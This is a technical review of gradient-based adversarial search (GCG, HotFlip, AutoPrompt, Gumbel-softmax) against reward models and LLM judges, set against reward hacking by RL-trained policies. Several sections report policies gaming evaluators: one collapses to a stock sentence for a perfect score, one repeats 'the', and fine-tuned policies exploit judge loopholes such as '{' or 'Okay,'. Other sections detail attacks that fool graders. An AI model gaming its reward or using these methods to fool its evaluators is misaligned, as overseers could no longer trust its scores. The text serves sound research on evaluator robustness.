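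At (a, c) the slopes are −0.5 and 0.5, and the best estimate is +1, for putting d first. One round earlier, the estimate for the same swap was −2, which was also correct because the second token was different. GCG recalculates the gradient every round because changing one token can change whether another raises or lowers the score. The swap brings the score to 4.75. From (d, c), every estimate is negative, and the table shows that no response scores higher.

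The estimates can't simply be added. At (a, a), the estimated change was +3 for putting c first and +6 for putting c second. These sum to +9 for making both swaps, but (c, c) scores 2.25, less than either swap achieves alone.

The search can also take a worse route if the first batch of random candidates happens not to include (a, c). The best remaining swap then puts c first, for a score of 3. From (c, a), the estimated change from putting c second is +1.5, but the true change is −0.75. For putting b second, the estimate is only +0.5, and the true change is +0.25. Because the search compares candidates by their true scores, it moves to (c, b), which scores 3.25.

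Every single-token swap from (c, b) lowers the score, so (c, b) is a local optimum. The best response, (d, c), scores 1.5 points higher, but reaching it requires changing both tokens. If GCG scores every swap in each round, it will alternate between (c, b) and (c, a) forever. An unlucky batch could help by forcing it down to (c, c), from which changing the first token to d gives (d, c), with a score of 4.75.

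A search that used the estimates without checking true scores would do even worse. From (c, a) it would move to (c, c), then put d second for an estimated gain of 5, but the true score would fall to 1. It would then return to (c, c) for an estimated gain of 7.5 and repeat these two moves indefinitely.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The swap estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to change single characters in news stories. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made a classifier label a story about Soweto as science and technology with 95% confidence. To find several edits that worked well together, *HotFlip* used beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each stage instead of only the best one. Beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when the wrong label had to have 90% confidence, and was more effective than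 greedy search.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used gradients to find short token sequences that work on any input. One of them, "zoning tapping fiennes", makes a sentiment classifier label positive film reviews as negative.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the gradient to shortlist tokens at one position and then measured the true effect of each. They wanted to draw out what a language model had already learned. Their best prompt for classifying film reviews added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. It reached 91% accuracy with the language model RoBERTa, compared with 85% for a prompt they wrote by hand. So this kind of search can produce odd text even when it isn't meant to fool the model.

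GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it spreads each round's candidates over all positions instead of choosing one position in advance. In the two-token example, a search that had to edit the first position first would choose c and get stuck at (c, b). Zou and colleagues tested both methods on making an open language model output an exact string. GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

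### Searching between tokens

Another approach drops the requirement that each position hold a real token, so the searcher can adjust the embeddings directly with ordinary gradient ascent. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack*, a study of process reward models, which score each step of reasoning. They added one adjustable embedding to the end of flawed maths solutions and optimised it for a higher score.

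The resulting embedding may not match any token. In the two-token example, the embeddings −10 and 14 would score 39, but no pair of tokens scores more than 4.75. As Tiwari and colleagues note, such embeddings do not occur in real use. Reinforcement learning cannot make a policy produce them, because a policy writes tokens.

A second version of the attack ends with real tokens. Each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the reward model receives a weighted average of the token embeddings. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise before calculating the weights, which imitates drawing a token at random while keeping the calculation differentiable.

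An average of several tokens is still not a token, so they added a penalty on the entropy of the probabilities:

penalty = −λ · Σ p log p, summed over all positions and tokens.

The penalty is zero when one token at each position has all the probability, and largest when the probability is spread evenly across tokens. λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, so the search could blend tokens freely early on but later had to settle on one for each position. This worked much better on the smallest of the three process reward models tested than on the other two.

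### How much the gradient contributes

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods, giving each the same amount of computation. Their main test was whether each method could make four open language models produce a set response. A second test used four embedding models, which search engines use to match passages with queries. An embedding model is more like a reward model than a language model is, because it reads a finished text and returns numbers. The search added 30 tokens to a passage to make its embedding more similar to those of a group of queries.

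The results on the two tests largely agreed. On the embedding models, the GCG variants PAL and MAC came first and second, with average ranks of 2.31 and 2.48, while GCG averaged 3.14. PAL makes small changes to how the search picks candidates, and MAC combines each gradient with those from earlier rounds. On the language models, continuous methods did worse than GCG, and HotFlip came last by a clear margin. The version of HotFlip tested always makes the swap with the best estimated effect and never checks the true effect, the same strategy that cycles in the two-token example.

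Surprisingly, a search with no gradient seems able to do about as well as standard GCG. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5 on the language models, against about 4.5 for GCG, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gradient does help, though, since PAL's average rank was about 3.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, found something similar with a sentiment classifier that correctly labelled 91% of positive film reviews. Adding three words to the start of each review cut accuracy on these reviews to 9% when they chose the words with gradients, and to 11% when they picked the best of randomly sampled words.

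These results suggest that the gradient explains only part of the difference between GCG and policy-gradient search. RAL, like the policy, has access only to scores, but it can test strings that no language model would write because it edits the text directly. The ability to start from any string and keep each improvement may matter more than the gradient. Neither comparison used a reward model, though, and the ranks show only which method did better, not how close any method came to the best possible string. Nobody can check that by testing every string, because there are about 10^100 strings of 20 tokens.

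### What the search requires and what stops it

GCG requires the evaluator's weights and a score that is differentiable with respect to the input tokens. Some evaluators have no such score. For example, if code is rewarded by the number of tests it passes, a small change in an embedding has no defined effect on the reward. The same is true of a language-model judge that writes out its verdict. But the probability the judge assigns to a particular verdict is differentiable, so someone with the judge's weights could attack that instead.

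Without a usable gradient, a searcher can switch to a method such as RAL, which works with any score but needs score differences to follow. Almost every one-token change to a failing program leaves it failing, so pass-or-fail tests rarely distinguish one candidate from another. Another option is to take the gradient from a similar model, as PAL can, and use the real evaluator only to score the candidates.

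GCG edits token IDs directly, and the tokens it chooses may change when the sequence is converted to text and tokenized again for the reward model. For example, GCG might place "un" next to "til", but the tokenizer may produce the single token "until", which may change the score. Many current versions, including those of GCG, PAL and MAC that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, discard candidates that change in this way.

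GCG also keeps the length of the string fixed, so it is badly suited to finding one of the simplest errors, a reward model's preference for longer answers. A policy writes answers of different lengths, so its samples show that longer ones score higher. GCG can swap tokens within a 20-token string but cannot reach a 200-token string that would score higher. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed insertions and deletions by treating each as a long series of swaps, since every later character shifts by one place. A searcher can also rerun GCG with a longer string.

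Local optima are harder to avoid. One gradient-free method in the comparison restarts from a new string after 50 rounds without progress, and another keeps a pool of the 128 best strings. One gradient-based method, GASLITE, makes seven swaps per round, but it tests candidates for each swap separately. These techniques give the search more chances to escape a local optimum, but they do not identify which combinations of tokens would work together.

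### Adding a term for fluency

Nothing in GCG's loss depends on whether a person or a language model would ever write the string. The searcher can add such a term and maximise

r(x, y) + λ · log π_ref(y|x),

where π_ref is the reference policy from RLHF. A string that the reference policy finds improbable now needs a higher score to make up for it.

This objective is closely related to the one used in reinforcement learning. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for π*, the best policy under the KL penalty, and multiplying by β gives

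β · log π*(y|x) = r(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y|x) − a constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt. So with the right fluency term, where λ equals β, the string that maximises the attacker's objective is also the best policy's most likely response. If a gradient attack and an RLHF run disagree on that string in practice, the difference would come from their searches rather than their objectives.

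Arockiaraj and colleagues tried a simpler fluency term on the sentiment classifier. They penalised triggers to which the language model GPT-2 assigned low probability, and allowed only common patterns of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also used beam search so that the words would fit together. Their readable triggers, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", reduced accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%, so fluency did not weaken the attack. But the triggers were only three words long, and treating "disgusting garbage" as negative is a fairly understandable mistake for a classifier.

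Requiring fluency seems to weaken an attack more when the string is longer. Two of the methods Ben-Tov and Sharif tested build a string from left to right, drawing each token from a language model's predictions. Both improved quickly and then levelled off, and neither matched the best methods. This may be partly because they stop once the string is complete, in some cases after using less than a tenth of the available computation.

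### Why a false argument is hard to build one swap at a time

GCG could in principle find a persuasive false argument, since an argument is a string of tokens. But it is hard to reach one by swapping one token at a time, because the words in an argument depend on one another.

Suppose a response says that rainfall fell, so less water reached a lake, so its level dropped. Reversing the argument means changing "fell" to "rose", "less" to "more" and "dropped" to "rose". With all three changes, the response reads just as well, and a reward model that hasn't learned the facts might score it higher. But with only one or two of them, the response contradicts itself. If the reward model penalises contradictions, the score falls before it rises, and a greedy search will usually stop before completing the reversal. This is the same trap as at (c, b), with three tokens instead of two.

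Testing the changes together is not practical either. With 20 positions and 256 shortlisted tokens at each, there are about 19 billion ways to change three tokens, but GCG tests only 512 candidates per round. The tokens needed may not be on the shortlist, because the gradient estimates the effect of each swap with the rest of the text unchanged.

Starting from random tokens is no easier. One sensible word in a string of nonsense doesn't make an argument, so it has little effect on the part of the score that depends on having an argument. A token that triggers a quirk in the reward model, however, raises the score immediately. Because GCG keeps whichever swap raises the score most in the current round, it tends to accumulate tokens that trigger quirks. The gibberish it produces is therefore poor evidence that the reward model has no fluent errors.

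A policy avoids this problem because it generates each word based on the words before it. Once it has written that rainfall rose, it is likely to continue with more water and a higher lake. An update that makes "rose" more likely in the first sentence therefore also changes the rest of the argument. Policy-gradient search can move from one coherent argument to another without passing through the contradictory versions in between.

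The evidence on this point is indirect. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Those rules are stricter than requiring fluency alone, and the classifier was small and old. Still, the result suggests that few useful swaps remain once the text has to make sense.

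An attacker can avoid the difficulty by starting with a false argument someone else has written. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, took flawed maths solutions and searched only for tokens to add to them. The search then only has to raise the argument's score, not construct the argument.

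## How improbable gradient-found strings are under a language model

If the high-scoring strings that gradient attacks find are extremely improbable under a language model, ordinary training will probably never sample them. Kwa and colleagues made an early measurement of how improbable such strings are while studying how large a reward model's errors can get.

### A string that scored 2.24

They examined two reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the mid-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each begun with five random tokens and continued by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat.

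The small model's scores on random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify because one high outlier could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result on Llama's text because a chatbot is a more realistic starting policy than a random token generator.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the paper also searches for them with accelerated coordinate gradient (ACG), a faster version of GCG. The best 133-token string scored 2.2377 on Starling, while Llama 2-chat's responses averaged −0.3329. (The paper omits the minus sign in one expression, but its stated result is correct only if the sign is included.) Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this 2.57-point gap implies that about 93% of judges would prefer the string to a response with an average score.

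Llama 2-chat gave the string a log-probability of −1339.7 nats, or about −10.1 per token. Uniform guessing over Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give −10.4 per token. The string's tokens were therefore, on average, only slightly more probable than under uniform guessing, so the string is almost certainly gibberish.

At that probability, Llama 2-chat would write the string about once in 10^582 samples. A training run of 10,000 steps with 512 responses per step draws about five million samples. A particular string will appear at least once on average only if its log-probability is above about −15.4 nats, so it can contain at most one token at −10.1 nats. This calculation assumes that the policy stays at its starting distribution, so it ignores the possibility that training makes the string more likely step by step.

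This result comes from one string, one optimiser and one fairly old reward model. ACG also used only three candidate replacements at each position, compared with 256 in GCG's original settings. A more thorough search might find a higher-scoring string, which could be more or less probable than this one.

### Why the probability of one string is not enough

Almost any exact long text is improbable under a language model. Suppose a chatbot writes a sensible 133-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token. The whole answer has a log-probability of −133 nats, so the chatbot would write exactly that answer about once in 10^58 samples. It still writes sensible answers nearly every time because there are so many of them.

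An evaluator error works the same way. If a reward model overrates flattery, the policy does not need to find one particular flattering answer. It needs to sample any answer from the class that the reward model overrates, and the probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

P(class) = Σ π_ref(y|x), over all responses y in the class.

For gibberish, the size of the class is usually unknown. If about 10^575 other strings were as improbable as the ACG string and scored equally well, one would likely turn up in five million samples. There are about 10^599 strings of 133 tokens, so these would make up about one in 10^24, which is too rare to rule out by scoring 30,000 random strings.

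The example does not show that such a class exists. Llama 2-chat puts nearly all of its probability on readable text, which leaves little for gibberish. But the log-probability of −1339.7 nats applies only to the exact string. To rule out other strings that trigger the same error, a researcher would have to know which parts of the string raise the score. If three of the tokens account for the whole increase, every response containing those three belongs to the class, whatever the other 130 are.

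### The cost under the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues also calculated how much KL divergence a policy would incur by using the string. Suppose the policy behaves like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and writes the string the other 1%. If α is the share of responses that use the string and q is its original probability, then for small α

KL ≈ α · ( log α − log q ) = 0.01 · ( −4.6 + 1339.7 ) = 13.35 nats.

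The average reward rises by 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026 points. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 1.3 points, about fifty times the gain.

Best-of-n selection is a useful yardstick for 13.35 nats. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If exact ties are rare, its KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Setting this to 13.35 gives n of about 1.7 million. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of that many responses would score about five standard deviations above the average. Starling's scores on Llama's text had a thinner upper tail than a bell curve, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller. Kwa and colleagues still conclude that selecting high-scoring responses from the chatbot would gain far more reward than the ACG string does for the same KL divergence.

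The string would become the best policy's usual response only if its 2.57-point advantage offset all 1339.7 nats, which requires a β below about 0.002. At a more typical β, the penalty would prevent this even if the search had found the string.

The penalty is much weaker against a class of responses that the reference policy already produces occasionally. The same formula applies, with q as the total probability of the class, if the policy keeps the relative probabilities inside the class unchanged. For example, raising the share of a rare but fluent exploit from one in a million responses to 1%, a ten-thousand-fold increase, adds only about 0.09 nats to the penalty.

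### Heavy tails and policies with almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for heavy-tailed errors. If the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

To build such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL cost is at most about

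(c/t) · log( 1 / P(reward > t) ).

The penalty falls towards zero as t rises if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than t. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to t, so the penalty stays roughly constant.

The table gives the values for c = 10. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

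| Threshold t | Share of responses above t in the new policy | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference policy in only one response in 100,000, yet its average reward is higher by at least 10. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have nearly the same average quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that explains the same theorem, notes that someone who saw only the policy's outputs could have trouble telling it from the reference policy. It also suggests bounding rewards or capping how much the odds of any action can change as remedies.

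The guarantee for light-tailed errors requires the errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample for when they are not. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But selecting for ever higher rewards eventually picks out middling responses with large positive errors, and the quality gain disappears.

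They think this kind of dependence explains an apparent conflict with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). That paper used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. Optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowered the gold score, which would be surprising if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality.

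### Whether training would find such a policy

In the heavy-tailed example, the reference policy produces a reward above 1,000,000 once in 10^18 responses. The highest reward among five million samples would typically be around 170, so those samples would give a policy-gradient run no information about responses that score above 1,000,000.

Even with better exploration, training might not shrink the KL divergence to zero. Many policies achieve a high reward under a KL penalty, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would grow together. Quality could then rise as well.

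They deliberately made the errors heavy-tailed in two experiments. The first used random numbers instead of text. Each item's reward was its quality plus an independent error, and they kept the item with the highest reward out of up to 65,536. With bell-curve errors, the quality of the chosen item kept rising with the number of items. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, in five of six cases, quality rose at first and then began to decline between 100 and 1,000 items. With an extremely heavy tail, quality never rose noticeably above the average.

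The second experiment trained the language model Pythia 1B with PPO. The reward was a reward model's score, which stood in for true quality, plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times a response used the word "the". The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Partway through training, the policy wrote fairly reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later, it wrote long runs of "the the the", and the reward passed one billion.

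So PPO can find an extreme error despite a KL penalty, but this error was very easy to approach gradually. "The" is one of the most common words in English, so the starting policy already used it in varying amounts and could learn from the differences in reward. The ACG string offers no such obvious starting point. Kwa and colleagues also left the rewards unclipped, and they note that clipping would have prevented the result.

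### Perplexity of other GCG strings

Most measurements of the improbability of GCG strings come from attacks on chatbots, because a defender can filter out improbable prompts. These studies usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the average number of nats per token. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The ACG string's 10.1 nats per token correspond to a perplexity of about 23,700.

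*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports similar perplexities for two GCG strings, one from an attack on Gemma and one from an attack on Llama. A string from an attack on Qwen was far less probable, with a perplexity of 689,161. These perplexities are averages over three Qwen models. Uniform guessing over their vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the models predicted the Qwen string worse than uniform guessing would.

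*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used GCG to find three-token endings that make a language-model judge answer "YES". These endings had perplexities between 1 million and 100 million. The paper's own method, which samples tokens from the model's predictions instead of using gradients, found tokens with perplexities between 1 and 100.

| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from a judge model's own predictions | 1 to 100 | 0 to 4.6 |
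| GCG string from an attack on Gemma | 18,204 | 9.8 |
| ACG string from the attack on Starling | about 23,700 | 10.1 |
| GCG string from an attack on Llama | 29,885 | 10.3 |
| GCG string from an attack on Qwen | 689,161 | 13.4 |
| GCG endings for judge models | 1 million to 100 million | 13.8 to 18.4 |

Different language models produced these figures, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the top row and the others is large enough to matter for training. At a perplexity of 100, a three-token ending has a log-probability of −13.8 nats and would appear about once in a million samples, or five times in a run of five million. At a perplexity of one million, it would appear once in 10^18 samples. Ordinary sampling can therefore produce some short endings, but usually not the ones GCG finds.

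The strings GCG finds seem to have high perplexity partly because of how GCG searches, and not only because of the errors they exploit. *Logit-Gap Steering* found other strings that work against chatbots and have a median perplexity of 23, close to that of ordinary instructions. GCG can also search for likelier strings if its loss includes a perplexity term, but *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that GCG then had trouble achieving both low perplexity and a successful attack, and succeeded less often. If GCG finds a high-perplexity string, that is therefore weak evidence that every string exploiting the same error is equally improbable.

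Perplexity is also a poor test of whether text is gibberish. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the language model GPT-2 gave "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045, although both are easy to understand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that computer code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter may reject harmless text.

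Gibberish can also be probable under a language model. After a few repetitions of the same word, a model usually predicts more of them, so a page of "the the the" can have a low perplexity. A policy may therefore reach repetitive gibberish much more easily than a string of 133 unrelated tokens, even though a reader would find both equally meaningless.

### Newer reward models

High-scoring gibberish still exists. Zhang and colleagues found a 13-point gap on a 2025 reward model, much larger than the 2.57 points on Starling. But the two studies used different searches and comparison texts, so their results cannot show whether gibberish has become easier to find.

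*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) is the closest thing to a broad gradient-based study of newer reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues tested ten open reward models, starting with single-token responses, which are few enough to test exhaustively. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

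Christian and colleagues scored every possible response, so an incomplete search cannot explain any error they missed. The highest-scoring tokens for one small Gemma-based model were sensible answers such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". Errors were easier to see at the bottom of the ranking, where "pathologist" appeared among words such as "killers" and "massacres". Across the ten models, they found that common tokens were overvalued, a bias that a policy could plausibly reach.

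A later GCG search over longer responses, which are too numerous to test one by one, found similar biases. The rankings also differed considerably between reward models, even ones from the same developer, so one string from Starling is weak evidence of how improbable another reward model's worst errors would be.

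## Experiments that ran both searches on the same evaluator

Most strings that input-gradient attacks find are too improbable for a policy to sample, so these attacks don't show what a policy would find if it trained on the same evaluator. Few researchers have run both searches on one evaluator, and Tiwari and colleagues come closest. They attacked three process reward models with optimised tokens, then used two of the models as the only reward in reinforcement learning. The tokens had failed completely against one of those two, but the policy trained on it reached a perfect score within 100 steps.

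### Adding tokens to flawed solutions

Two of the process reward models were Skywork models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the third was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success at each step, so Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen model is designed to detect the first mistake, so the researchers used its lowest step score.

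Tiwari and colleagues used problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They optimised one sequence of tokens to raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from 2024, then added the same tokens to eight solutions to problems from 2025. They put the tokens after the solution for the Skywork models, but between the question and the solution for the Qwen model, because text after a wrong step can't change that step's score.

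| Process reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New problems, before and after adding 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

On the smallest model, the attack's 100 tokens quadrupled the score and raised it nearly as much on new problems, so the error doesn't depend on a particular solution. The attack barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores. On the Qwen model, it lowered the scores of the solutions it was optimising.

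The attack did not favour fluent text, but the sequences for the smallest model consisted mostly of formatting tokens and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A hundred of these in a row would look like gibberish. But a policy already writes "Therefore" in many of its solutions, and the score rose with the number of tokens, so GRPO might be able to learn the same bias in small steps. Other gradient attacks have produced readable text, including at least one that Zhang and colleagues list in a table sorting earlier attacks on reward models and judges by method and readability.

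### Training a policy on two of the same models

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on the 2024 problems. The process reward model supplied the only reward, and they tracked how often the final answers were correct.

With Skywork 1.5B as the evaluator, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar collapse with a different evaluator.

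The Skywork policy still wrote full solutions, so what it had learned was less obvious. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from the mathematics, they should remain after rewording.

The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, a drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share of the gain to style.

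Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, though the researchers did not run that check on the 1.5B model. The remaining 57% does not necessarily come from better reasoning, because a reworded solution can keep its number of steps, choice of theorems and confident conclusion, all of which might raise the score of a wrong answer. The 43% estimates how much came from wording, and the share that came from evaluator errors of every kind could be much larger.

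The token attack also reached higher scores on this evaluator than GRPO did. On new problems, flawed solutions with the 100 tokens averaged 0.924, while the trained policy averaged 0.641. So GRPO had not found the highest-scoring errors, or had not fully exploited them.

### What each search could change

Two tests run before training did not predict what happened in training. Both made the Qwen model look like a more reliable evaluator than the larger Skywork model. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but left the solution alone, the score Qwen gave fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.45 for Skywork. Qwen also resisted the token attack.

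The token attack had to keep the flawed solution. Because the lowest step score counted, high-scoring text elsewhere could not make up for a wrong step, so the added tokens had to change the score of the wrong step itself. The policy, however, could leave the solution out. A response with no mathematics has no mathematical mistakes, so its lowest step score can be high.

Using the lowest score also favours short responses. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a one-step response avoids low scores 90% of the time, but a ten-step solution does so only 35% of the time. *Stop Summation* argues that summing step rewards is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models, and it proposes using the minimum of the future rewards. Its method assigns credit differently from the Qwen run, but the collapse suggests that a minimum needs an additional reward for progress.

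Anyone could have found this error without a gradient, by giving the reward model the empty sentence and looking at the score.

*AdvJudge-Zero* tested language-model judges with strings that a language model was likely to write, both as replacements for the whole answer and as additions to a wrong solution. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the judge Qwen3-30B accepted the single word "Okay," as a replacement on 85% of the problems where it had rejected the original answer. Strings added after a wrong solution succeeded at most 23% of the time on the Qwen and Gemma judges. An audit that only added text would therefore have made these judges look much safer.

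The paper also reports GRPO runs in which the policy was given none of the strings. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. After the judge was fine-tuned on the discovered strings, none of the 20 runs collapsed. This suggests that the string search and the policies exploited related errors, though the string search used no gradients.

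An attacker can also change the whole answer indirectly. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to tune an instruction for a second language model, which writes the answers. The attack raised judges' scores more than previous attacks.

### A robust model or a weak attack

The Qwen model may be less resistant to the token attack than it appears. With one added token, the best score the attack found was 0.355, down from 0.658 with none. Every token in that position may lower the score, or the optimiser may have missed one that raises it. Trying every token in the vocabulary on all eight solutions would take about 1.2 million forward passes. Christian and colleagues' exhaustive test of single-token responses shows that this kind of check is feasible.

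On the larger Skywork model, the attack scored slightly lower with 100 tokens than with 50, and with one token it ended below the baseline. This is another reason to think a better search might have found more on both 7B models.

Tiwari and colleagues also used Gumbel-softmax rather than GCG. Continuous methods like Gumbel-softmax did worse than GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison on language models. If each of the 1,000 iterations ran the eight solutions once, the attack used about 8,000 forward and backward passes, while GCG with its original settings scores 256,000 strings.

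Taking the minimum also makes gradient search harder. Only the step with the lowest score contributes to the gradient, so the gradient does not show whether a change will lower another step's score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because raising one step's score lowered others. That would explain why the optimiser did not find a high-scoring string, but one could still exist.

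The results also rest on few solutions and one random seed. Without added tokens, the Qwen model gave an average score of 0.658 to one set of eight solutions and 0.287 to the other. With so much variation between the sets, eight solutions are too few to measure the model's robustness precisely. The different insertion points make it even harder to compare the Qwen and Skywork models.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show how a small search budget can make a model look more robust than it is. They made random character and word edits to passages to fool a search-engine model, before and after training it to resist such edits. The training seemed to help a great deal when the search ran for up to 128 rounds of edits, but much less when it ran for up to 512 rounds with more candidates per round.

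### When resistance to edits carried over to training

Tamber and colleagues also studied reward models, and their results suggest that resistance to token edits can help in reinforcement learning. They took responses that annotators had rejected and edited them until the reward model scored them above the chosen response. Against a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 95.3% of the time. Swaps that a language model suggested without gradients succeeded 99.3% of the time, needed about half as many edits, and left the text more readable.

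The researchers then trained a second version of the reward model to resist several kinds of attack at once. The success rate of gradient-guided swaps fell to 64.7%, but the language model's swaps still worked 97.0% of the time. Policies trained on the second version drifted less from their starting point than policies trained on the original.

The hardened reward models also led to slightly better answers. In one comparison at β = 0.02, a language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained on the hardened version 46.1% of the time and those from the other policy 39.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. This comparison used 8B reward models, while the edit attacks were on the 3B version. The hardening also covered random edits, inserted sentences and small changes to embeddings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gradient-guided swaps alone.

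Bukharin and colleagues compared TextFooler, a simpler editing attack that replaces words with synonyms, with ordinary reinforcement learning on three large reward models. TextFooler did not use gradients here. The researchers trained the reinforcement learning policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Human judges counted how often each method produced a response that the reward model wrongly preferred.

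| Reward model | TextFooler | Over-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 18% | 18% |

With about 50 pairs per method, even the difference on the 70B model could be chance. The methods may also have found different errors despite their similar success rates. TextFooler slightly altered the wording of existing answers, while over-trained policies in a separate experiment with a simulated gold standard often wrote good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

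### Predicting which error a policy finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how much the starting distribution matters. They used seven language-model judges that compare maths answers with a reference answer, and 14 patterns of worthless response, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of responses per step to get what they call the pattern's exposure. For example, if a policy writes a pattern in 4% of its 256 responses per step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about six rewarded responses per step.

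The untrained policy, again Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote such responses 19 times in 174,760 samples. In three control runs of 300 steps, it never learned to exploit the judge. Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with each of the 14 patterns mixed in at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. With the same judge and problems, all three fine-tuned policies learned to exploit the judge.

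No run had a KL penalty, and each judge had the same errors throughout, so the likely obstacle in the control runs was that the policy almost never wrote the patterns. A few supervised examples did make evaluator errors reachable, which answers part of the question that Razin and colleagues' work on supervised fine-tuning left open.

Across all the judges, 12 of the 33 runs with fine-tuned policies led to exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers added just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either accepted less often or written less often than the other. The pattern with higher exposure took hold first in all six.

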